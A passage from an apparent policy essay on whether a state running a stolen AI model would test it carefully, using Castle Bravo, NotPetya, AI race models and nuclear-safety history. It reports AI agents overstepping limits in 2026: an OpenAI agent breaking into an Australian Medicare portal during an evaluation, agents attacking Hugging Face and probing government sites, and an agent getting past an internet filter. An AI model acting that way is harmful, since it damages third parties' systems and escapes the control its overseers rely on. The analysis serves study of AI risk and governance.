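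Some of the harm did come back to the United States. The fallout reached American ships and servicemen as well as the islanders. After the Lucky Dragon returned to port, Japanese doctors and newspapers made the accident known around the world, and the United States greatly enlarged the danger zone. In 1955 it paid Japan 2 million dollars without accepting legal liability. But less than four weeks after Bravo, it exploded the next bomb in the series, which yielded 11 megatons instead of the predicted 4, and it kept testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958.

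The islanders waited much longer for money. An agreement that took effect in 1986 gave them a fund of 150 million dollars and closed American courts to their claims. A tribunal it also set up later awarded more than 2 billion dollars for the whole testing programme, far more than the fund could pay. The American government says it has spent over 600 million dollars in all, including health care and resettlement. Hardly anybody planning the test in 1954 would have expected the government to be paying compensation in 1986.

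A state secretly running a stolen AI model would probably expect even less of the harm it caused abroad to come back to it. The American government could keep the bomb's design secret but could not deny setting it off. But the victims of Bravo were an ally and a people under American rule, neither of whom could retaliate. A state whose stolen model harmed a rival power would have more to fear, if the rival could identify the state responsible.

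### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program now known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The attackers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, Ukrainian accounting software that many local firms used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread between computers by itself, using passwords it found on infected machines and a Windows flaw that the American National Security Agency had once exploited.

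The NotPetya cyberattack crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business, among many others. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for what it called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, and an American official put the damage at more than $10 billion. Russia denied involvement.

NotPetya also hit Russia. The country's largest oil company, state-controlled Rosneft, had to switch to a backup control system, though it said that production continued. The steelmaker Evraz reported an attack on its computers, and Home Credit Bank temporarily stopped serving customers at its branches. If the White House was right that Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, this supports the claim that harm spills back onto the attacker's own country. However, the publicly known losses in Russia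 were small compared with those of companies abroad.

The United States retaliated slowly. It imposed sanctions in March 2018, almost nine months after NotPetya, and in October 2020 it indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, none of whom has stood trial. The indictment also accuses them of sabotaging the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018. That attack caused far less damage outside its target than NotPetya did, so the officers may have learned to aim better, but they had not stopped attacking.

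NotPetya resembles a secretly run AI model more closely than Bravo does, since a state agency released software that it could deny owning and could no longer control. But NotPetya was a deliberate attack, and the attackers may have foreseen and accepted some of the damage outside Ukraine. An operator that wants to avoid any accident should be more careful than they were.

### The Medicare portal

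In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. The company was running it as an agent in an internal evaluation, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to date the break-in to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The agent found that it could send the server instructions through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

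The damage was slight. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a large accident would unfold, but we can still learn a good deal from it about who notices harm abroad.

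OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the break-in at the government health portal. It found the intrusion in a review of old test and training runs that it began after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American AI company. It had documented the incident by 12 August, but it was not until 10 September that it emailed a public inbox for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the message the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

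OpenAI did face consequences once Australia knew. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This supports the self-interest argument, because exposure hurt the company and it became more careful, but it began monitoring in this way only after the exposure.

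Legal penalties look unlikely. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news digest compiled partly by AI, reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also claims that the agent broke no current law, but an Associated Press account, carried in Arabic by Arab 48 as *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), says this is unclear.

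On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could impose large fines. AI companies would have to report serious incidents quickly and let outside experts test their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). These measures match Shavell's conditions rather well. Reporting makes it harder to escape blame, fines make the company bear some of the cost of the harm, and outside tests give the authorities knowledge they lacked. Until the measures become law, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

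### What a secret operator could expect

In all three cases some of the harm came back to the operator, so a state that completely ignored harm to foreigners would misjudge its own interest. But the victims bore most of the harm, and the largest penalties came late. I would put a secret operator nearer the 10% row of the table than the 50% row, although three cases are too few to establish a number.

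Spillback into the operator's own country could be greater for an AI model than for NotPetya if the model kept spreading and adapting after it escaped. Such an accident would begin to resemble the loss of control that governments already fear. But many smaller accidents would never affect the operator's country. For example, an agent could quietly alter records in one foreign network without touching any computer at home.

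A victim can't retaliate without knowing whom to blame. American officials took almost eight months to publicly accuse Russia of the NotPetya cyberattack, even though it started in Ukraine, where Russia had an obvious motive. If a stolen model damaged a hospital while searching for something else, there might be no such clue to who was running it.

The best argument for relying on self-interest is that exposure would reveal the theft as well as the damage. This gives the state a strong reason to prevent accidents that foreigners could trace, but also a reason to stay silent after one. OpenAI could email Services Australia, however late, and offer its evidence. A secret operator that sent the same email would be confessing to the theft, so the victims would have to find the fault themselves while the harm continued.

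## Deadlines and the price of delay

An operator can fear an accident and still decide that another month of testing isn't worth the delay. In the worked example, the state lost 1 unit for each month of delay and stopped testing after about a month and a half. If it loses 2 units a month instead, the same stopping rule has it stop after about half a month, with a remaining risk of 14.4%.

| Monthly cost of delay | Months of testing | Remaining risk |
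|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 14.4% |
| 2.8 or more | None | 20% |

An accident does 20 units of damage in every row. Doubling the loss from delay cancels the effect of doubling the damage, so a state with a lot to lose will not necessarily be careful. Still, a state that stood to lose 2,000 units would accept a 7.2% risk only if it lost 100 units for each month of delay. A government that feared for its survival would have to be in a desperate hurry to be that careless. Whether a secret operator could be in such a hurry depends on why it stole the model and whom it is racing.

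### A theft with a short shelf life

A state that secretly runs a stolen model has no customers to lose while it tests, but testing still reduces the total benefit. The model will soon go out of date, so months spent on testing leave less time to use it. If it stayed useful forever, testing would only postpone the benefit.

Moonshot's latest model more than doubled its predecessor's score on the company's hacking test. If a state spent half a year testing a stolen model, it might find that anyone could now download a better one. For some uses, a stolen model loses its value even sooner. If the agency wants it to find security holes in foreign software, the developer and its customers can use the original to find and close the same holes.

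The theft may also be discovered. The developer could then warn likely targets, and its government could respond with sanctions or sabotage. Each extra month of preparation is another month in which someone in the programme could reveal the theft before the state has gained anything from it. But fear of discovery can also be a reason to go slowly, because an accident could easily expose the theft.

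A state that steals a model is usually behind its rivals, since otherwise it would have less reason to steal. Leaders who approved a risky theft to catch up will probably want results soon.

An operator can lose less from delay without skipping the tests. It might let the model summarise intercepted documents on an isolated computer while engineers check whether it is safe to connect to a network. A month of testing then delays only the uses the state is still holding back. This works well for translation and analysis but badly for hacking or long research projects, where the model needs the access that makes it dangerous.

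### Racing from behind

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the earliest formal models of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it hates to see another team win.

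Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities, and that the leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead, which then becomes its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − enmity). Comparing the two shows that the leader can hold off the follower as long as its own safety is no higher than

s = lead ÷ enmity

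With enmity at its maximum of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.3 without falling behind, and two evenly matched teams can maintain none. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much the teams know about their own and each other's abilities.

Stealing a developer's model weights shrinks its lead. In this model, a developer that knew of the theft and feared the thief would cut its own safety margin too, while one that did not know would leave it unchanged. The thief can follow the developer's releases in the news, so it knows roughly how far behind it is, but the developer may not know that it has a close competitor.

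The teams in that model choose once, without the option of waiting to learn more. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

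The state that is behind often waits. If hostility is only moderate, losing is not bad enough to justify the risk, and if the state is far behind, cutting corners would not help it much. It takes the risk when the two states are bitter enemies and it is close enough to benefit. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls again.

A state that is years behind has little to gain from taking risks, but a successful theft can give it a chance and therefore a reason to gamble. Such a state may also be more dangerous than the laggard in the model. In the model, knowledge both makes a state more capable and helps it run any given version more safely, but a thief gets the capability without most of the knowledge.

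Stafford and his colleagues also found that making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy riskier versions of it, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. For example, an agency that had built a decent filter for a stolen model might feel able to connect the model to networks it would otherwise have avoided.

### When rivals cannot see each other

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also study states that must decide how much to invest in safety. The states differ in ability and do not know exactly how able the other side is. Armstrong's two-team formula shows why better information could raise or lower that investment. A leader has more room to invest in safety if it learns that its rival is far behind, and less if it learns that its rival is close. A developer that discovered the theft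 of its weights would learn that its rival is close.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that respond to each other over time. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the stronger firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

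The outcome depends on how the disaster risk compares with the rewards of speed. Restraint cannot last if the risk is below

(1 − g) × (α − β)

and mutual racing cannot last if the risk is above

(1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, as in one of the paper's examples, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, it is stable for both firms to slow down or for both to race, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both slowed down.

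Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's newest work stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time, until the firm deploys it. A firm can now race unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk lies between the two limits, the firms keep holding back only if this delay is short enough.

In their example, if the disaster risk stays constant at 0.9 and both firms keep to the safe pace, each firm's future profits, discounted for time and for the chance of disaster, are worth 0.400 times its current rate of profit. For a firm that breaks away, the figure is 0.345 if its rival notices at once and close to 0.417 if its rival takes a very long time to notice. Breaking away therefore increases a firm's expected profits only if it stays secret for long enough.

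Fudenberg and Koh designed their model for companies, though they think it may also fit competition between the United States and China. In their model, a firm earns nothing from a hidden AI model and endangers nobody with it until deployment, whereas a state secretly running a stolen one uses it, and risks an accident, from the first day. Because its rival may never find out, the state can gain the benefits of speed without provoking a response, which should make racing more tempting. But it also runs the risk the whole time, which should make it more careful, at least about harm to itself.

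Information about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong's model but supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival start racing and race in return, and the prospect of that response restrains both. A state would run a stolen model for months or years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to its situation, and in that model secrecy does harm.

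### How much of the hurry comes from the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a company's hurry comes from competition. Gan considers three companies from the time AI can automate the engineering behind new AI models until it surpasses human scientists in every field, and asks how much safer another month of delay would have to make a company for the company to accept it.

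A company that wanted its profits soon and counted only its own share of the danger would accept a month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, by at least 0.0075. Once the companies also compete for a prize that favours whoever arrives first, each requires a reduction of 0.083, so the race makes the stopping rule's threshold for delay about eleven times as high.

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not measure real companies. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would put half their computing power into research, and took their 18-month pace from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Under a common rule binding all three companies, the same period would last 69 months. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would under the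 common rule.

An agency that steals a model to read foreign mail is not competing for such a prize, and its loss from delay may be close to the lower figure. A state that steals one to overtake a rival's AI research is competing for one, and it can't agree to a common rule without admitting to the programme.

### A disaster that everyone shares

In the race models discussed so far, fear of a shared disaster can slow the race somewhat. Tan claimed in December 2025 that making the disaster larger does not slow it, which would mean that fear has almost no effect.

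Suppose, for example, that deploying first costs 10 and brings a prize of 100 if the AI works, which it does 80% of the time. The loser of the race gets none of the prize. If the AI fails, both players lose 1,000.

deploy first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

let the rival deploy: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

A player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by standing aside. If failure means a loss of 10,000, the expected payoffs become −1,930 for deploying and −2,000 for standing aside. The difference is still 70 because the expected loss from failure is the same in both cases. Tan calls the cases in which a player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

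The result holds only if the second line of the calculation is right that the rival is certain to deploy, that its AI is just as likely to fail, and that a failure hurts the bystander as much as the player that caused it. If nobody deployed when the player stood aside, the alternative to −130 would be 0, and the player would wait. The prospect of a shared disaster therefore fails to deter a player only when that player believes it cannot stop its rival from deploying.

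Many accidents with a stolen model would not meet these conditions, because they would wreck the operator's own networks and leave its rival unharmed. In the example, an extra loss of more than 350 that fell only on the player who deployed would deter it from deploying, since a 20% chance of losing 350 is an expected loss of 70. Tan proposes a financial penalty that works the same way, because only the deploying player pays it.

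This complicates the case for self-interest, because a government's fear of losing control of an AI seemed to be its best reason for caution. If its leaders believe that a foreign company will soon run the same risk anyway, fear of a worldwide catastrophe may restrain them less than fear of an ordinary accident at home.

Distrust of a rival strengthens the incentive to go first. If the player thinks that the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of working, it loses 300 by standing aside, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. A state that thought American companies were reckless might rush a stolen model into use, sincerely believing that this would make the world safer.

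### An experiment with private risk

People do not always follow such calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 paid volunteers online, paired them up to race against each other, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the unsafe choice also paid better in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

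Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Nobody else could get hurt, so this was a fairly pure test of whether a private stake makes people careful. The researchers had planned in advance to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to gambling, the maximum risk had no significant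 effect.

Some of the unsafe play made good sense because a small lead was worth a lot and took only a small risk. If two players always play safe in a nine-round race, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins. Even with the 90% maximum, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected reward is about 99 points.

The rival's behaviour was the best predictor of what a player did next. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would do the same roughly doubled (estimates range from 1.8 to 2.4 times). The claim in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, has less support. It comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. In one full version of that analysis, the effect was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048), and in the other it was not significant (p =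 0.113).

The volunteers, who were playing for a couple of pounds, seem to have paid more attention to their rival than to the size of their own risk. Officials with a country to protect would probably think harder, but a state secretly running a stolen model also has good reason to watch its rival closely.

### The marshal beside the rocket

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet Union's Strategic Rocket Forces, had a very large personal stake in preventing an accident. In October 1960 he was supervising the first test launch of the R-16, an intercontinental missile, at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union wanted a missile it could launch quickly in a war, and Nedelin was under pressure to fly this one before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution.

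On 23 October technicians filled the rocket with a fuel and an acid that ignite when they touch. Then faults appeared. The acid would slowly damage the rocket, so it could stand fuelled for only a couple of days, but draining it and sending it away for repair would have taken weeks. The commission in charge decided to repair it on the pad with its tanks still full.

The next evening Nedelin sat in a chair near the rocket while a large crowd of engineers and soldiers worked on and around it. About half an hour before the planned launch, a control device in the wrong position started the second-stage engine, and the flame burned through the full tanks below. Nedelin died in the fire. Estimates of the death toll range from 74 to well over 100. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not print the true story until 1989.

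The next attempt to launch an R-16 came in February 1961, more than three months after the fire. Draining and repairing the rocket would have delayed the programme by a few weeks, so rushing was a mistake even by the commander's own goals. His stake in the outcome did not prevent it. He may have thought the danger was small, in which case having more to lose would hardly have changed his mind, or he may have thought the risk worth taking to meet the date. He also had superiors to satisfy.

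The comparison with AI holds better for time pressure than for the kind of risk. Delay makes both less useful, a loaded rocket within days and a stolen model over months. But a rocket crew can see the danger beside them, while the officials who decide to connect a stolen model to a network would probably be far from the damage.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 despite an intense commercial race. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, following its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

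In September OpenAI went further. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

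These pauses are evidence against Tan's prediction that limited disasters will not slow an AI race because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI slowed down after a limited disaster, even though each week of delay cost it money and perhaps put its lead at risk.

Outside pressure explains part of this. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The August pause therefore came after the victim had already disclosed the accident. By late September, the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research had published investigations of the attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed.

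The September decisions fit the self-interest argument better. According to the Indian agency, OpenAI reacted to a breach during its own training, and its own tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But the Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, which would make the pause look more like a response to embarrassment. A company under investigation also has strong reasons not to release a model that oversteps its limits. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each motive mattered.

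The pauses also had limits. On 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large training run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. It had just rated the model its first to reach "critical", the highest level of danger on its cybersecurity scale. The released version refused advanced hacking requests, which let the company manage the danger without a long delay.

A secret operator would have no senators or reporters to answer to, and it would also gain less from restraint. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic and its other competitors could see it and respond, and several of their leaders were calling for the same thing. Competitors would not see a secret operator pause, so they would not slow down in return.

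A state that has stolen its model could even treat a rival's public pause as an opportunity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind develops at full speed even when both firms are cooperating, and holds back only once it has caught up. A state with a stolen model will usually be the one behind.

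## Whether officials act on the state's interest

Particular officials decide when to stop testing a stolen model, and an accident may harm them far less than it harms their state. The worked example assumed that officials wanted only to keep the state's total cost low. Real officials also want to keep their jobs, protect their budgets and please their superiors. When these aims conflict with the state's interest, a state with good reason to be careful can still run the model carelessly.

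### Agents with interests of their own

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or a ruler, relies on an agent who has other interests and knows things the principal doesn't. A homeowner who pays a roofer to mend a leak, for example, can't easily tell whether he replaced the rotten boards or just covered them up. If she could see all his work, his wish to save money would do little harm, because she could refuse to pay for bad work.

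A secret AI programme probably has a chain of these relationships. The ruler depends on a minister, who depends on the head of an agency, who depends on a project director and a team of engineers. The engineers know the most about the model and the ruler knows the least. The ruler may be terrified of an accident, but the engineers will share that fear only if everyone in between passes it on.

Agents commonly fail their principals through blame avoidance, which means escaping responsibility for a bad outcome even when this harms the organisation's goals. The American political scientist Kent Weaver described it in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. The tactics he lists include passing the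 buck, finding a scapegoat and keeping an awkward question off the agenda.

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, applied the idea to officials of all kinds in *The Blame Game* (2011). He explains that people blame somebody when they see an avoidable harm and a person responsible for it. An official can therefore avoid blame by playing down the harm or by arranging in advance for responsibility to lie elsewhere. In a secret AI programme, a director might describe a model's attempt to get around its limits as a software fault, or let another department connect the model to the network. He might also follow an outdated safety checklist to the letter, so that nobody can accuse him of breaking a rule.

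Some officials may want to prevent an accident but not know how, while others know how but have taken money or favours to look away. Better training helps with the first problem and checks on bank accounts help with the second. Neither does much about officials who avoid blame to protect their careers, because they can be both competent and honest about money.

Officials' motives are harder to identify in real cases. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang compared Chinese companies with and without political connections. The worker death rate was two to three times as high at the connected companies. These companies received fewer reports of major safety violations in years without deaths, but as many as the others in years with fatal accidents. Their protection seems to have ended when somebody died. Bribery could explain this, but so could inspectors' fear of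 offending a powerful company until a death made silence riskier for them. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

### An official who loses only 5

In the worked example, the state loses 20 units in an accident and 1 unit for each month of testing. Suppose the official in charge can shift most of the blame for an accident to a contractor, so that she loses only 5 units. Her superiors still hold her responsible for every month of delay. She therefore does no testing and accepts the full 20% risk of an accident, as a state would if it counted only 5 of the 20 units.

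The official's choice gives the state an expected loss of 4 units, compared with 2.91 if she had acted on the state's interest. The stopping rule in the worked example gives the result for officials who have more or less to lose than she does.

| What an accident costs the official | Months of testing | Remaining risk | Expected cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 20% | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14.4% | 3.36 |
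| 20 | 1.5 | 7.2% | 2.91 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 3.6% | 3.19 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.4% | 4.08 |

Officials can also be more careful than is good for the state. An official who expected to go to prison after any accident might count an accident as a loss of 100 units and test for almost four months. The state would be slightly worse off than if she had not tested at all, though foreigners who might suffer from an accident would much prefer her to the official who can blame a contractor.

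An official may skip tests that the state would want if she bears all the harm from a delay but only a quarter of the harm from an accident. If she bore a quarter of both, she would test for exactly as long as the state wanted. In practice, it is usually easier to blame someone for a delay than for an accident. A minister can see from a calendar that a project is three months late, but he can't see the accident that those three months prevented.

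### Sagan's answer to Waltz

Kenneth Waltz expected new nuclear states to look after their warheads out of self-interest. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, answered him in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a book the two wrote as a debate. Sagan accepts that leaders intend to act rationally, but he gives several reasons why the large organisations they have to work through may produce results they didn't intend.

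Organisations cannot think through every possibility, so they often take the first option that seems good enough and look for problems only where past experience leads them to expect any. They also rely on routines, because hundreds of people cannot coordinate their work if everyone decides what to do from scratch each day. A routine that worked well last year can become dangerous when circumstances change, and the people following it may not notice the change.

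Sagan also describes goal displacement, in which people fixate on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of its purpose. An office whose job is to make a stolen model safe might report each month how many tests the model has passed. Its staff would then have a reason to prefer tests the model is likely to pass.

Organisations contain smaller units that compete with each other. Weapon operators, field commanders and headquarters staff want different things. In a secret AI programme, the analysts who use the model might want it to search more networks, while the security staff might want to keep it locked up. The unit with better connections may get its way.

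Blame avoidance makes it harder for organisations to learn from their mistakes. Sagan argues that senior people have good reason to blame a junior operator after an accident, because this clears them of fault and firing the operator is usually cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they report as few incidents as they can. Even leaders who sincerely want to prevent the next accident then lack the information to do so.

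### Accidents with American weapons

Sagan took his main evidence from the United States because he thought it was a hard case for his theory. The country had a professional military under firm civilian control, so any problems he found there were likely to be worse elsewhere.

Several of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for the start of a war.

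On 28 October, the North American air defence command received a warning that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When no explosion followed, its officers found that a radar operator had loaded a training tape simulating an attack.

The incident at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana best illustrates how officials avoid blame. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers there rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators came after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. This happened in secret, among people the government had vetted and trusted with nuclear weapons, and it involved the danger their leaders most wanted to prevent.

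Sagan found that the commands did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three incidents, and repeated many of the dangerous operations during a short nuclear alert in 1973. He also describes a safety measure that created a new danger. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling above the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that it would know if the Soviet Union attacked the site. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and if it had crashed and one had gone off, the explosion would have looked like a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs did crash near Thule. The bombs' conventional explosives scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

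Newer nuclear states have had similar trouble. In *Nuclear Dangers in South Asia*, Sagan (2004) describes a special inspection of a missile factory in Hyderabad, led by India's defence secretary in January 2001, at which a missile launched by accident, flew through one official's body and injured five workers. Leaders of secret programmes also depend on what their own officials choose to tell them. In May 1998, shortly before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, senior intelligence officers told the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that India and Israel were about to bomb the test site. The warning was false. Sagan could not tell whether the officers had believed it or invented it, and Sharif was no better able to tell at the time.

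### Waltz's rejoinder

Waltz and his supporters can accept that all these incidents happened. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. They think fear of nuclear war explains much of this record. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) summarizes their second argument, that keeping nuclear weapons safe and ready is fairly easy because a state needs only a few, and they are small enough to move and hide. Most of Sagan's stories come from an enormous arsenal that crews kept ready to launch within minutes, and few new nuclear states will have anything like it.

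Sagan replies that the United States was partly lucky. Knopf doubts that history alone can decide between Sagan and Waltz, since settling the matter would take perhaps several nuclear wars. The contest is also rather unfair to Waltz because, as Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out, a single counterexample would prove him wrong and Sagan right.

Fear of catastrophe may have helped to prevent the worst outcome with nuclear weapons, but it did not prevent serious accidents. The American defence department has acknowledged 32 between 1950 and 1980, including crashes, fires and lost bombs. A secret operator that feared only the largest disasters could likewise have serious accidents.

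The comparison with the Strategic Air Command favours the self-interest argument in one respect, because a secret AI programme could be much smaller. It might have a few dozen people who all know each other, with fewer competing units and fewer layers between the engineers and the minister. But it would also have fewer people who could contradict a director's account of what went wrong.

*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest, notes that Sagan seems to have little objection to the spread of nuclear weapons if states manage them properly. This concedes a good deal to Waltz. It also means Sagan's argument, if it is right, doesn't count against every secret programme, because a state could in principle organise one so that bad news reached senior officials.

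### China's death ceilings

If officials have too little personal stake in preventing accidents, their leaders can try to give them more. China did this on a large scale in 2004. According to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, the programme followed years of increasingly severe accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces. Each province received a "death ceiling" for each category of accidental death, and if it exceeded one, its officials would find it harder to win promotion.

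Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with the ceilings set for them. Suppose a province's ceiling is 100 mine deaths this year. Its officials can make the mines safer, but they can't control the exact number of deaths, because accidents depend partly on chance. If all the reports were honest, such provinces should report 101 or 102 deaths about as often as 98 or 99.

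Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category. Provinces often reported a number just below the ceiling and much less often one just above it. The economists take this as a sign that officials manipulated the figures. An official whose province had already reached 100 deaths would have a strong reason to leave out the next one or record it in January.

The break does not prove that every province near its limit was lying. An official might have closed the most dangerous mines in December, which would have saved lives at least until they reopened. But real safety measures alone could not easily produce such a clean break. The method also can't show how many deaths went unreported in total, because it detects manipulation only near the limit. A province that hid half of its deaths and finished far below the limit would look like a success.

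The incentives may still have done some good. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave safety incentives to city officials. Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at different levels of government strengthen each other, so that a provincial governor who wants fewer deaths gets more help from mayors who want the same. But if the mayors and the governor both wanted low numbers, they may have prevented more accidents, hidden more of them, or both.

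A ruler who told the director of a secret AI programme to keep incidents to two a year at most would face the same difficulty. When a miner dies in China, his family at least knows, and economists could obtain the death figures and look for a break in them. But if a stolen model got around its limits, hardly anybody outside the programme would know, and an engineer could delete the record in a few seconds.

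### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

Important safety information can also get lost when nobody tries to hide it. The best-documented case concerns the RBMK, a Soviet reactor type that was cooled by water and used graphite to sustain the chain reaction. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed the evidence in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

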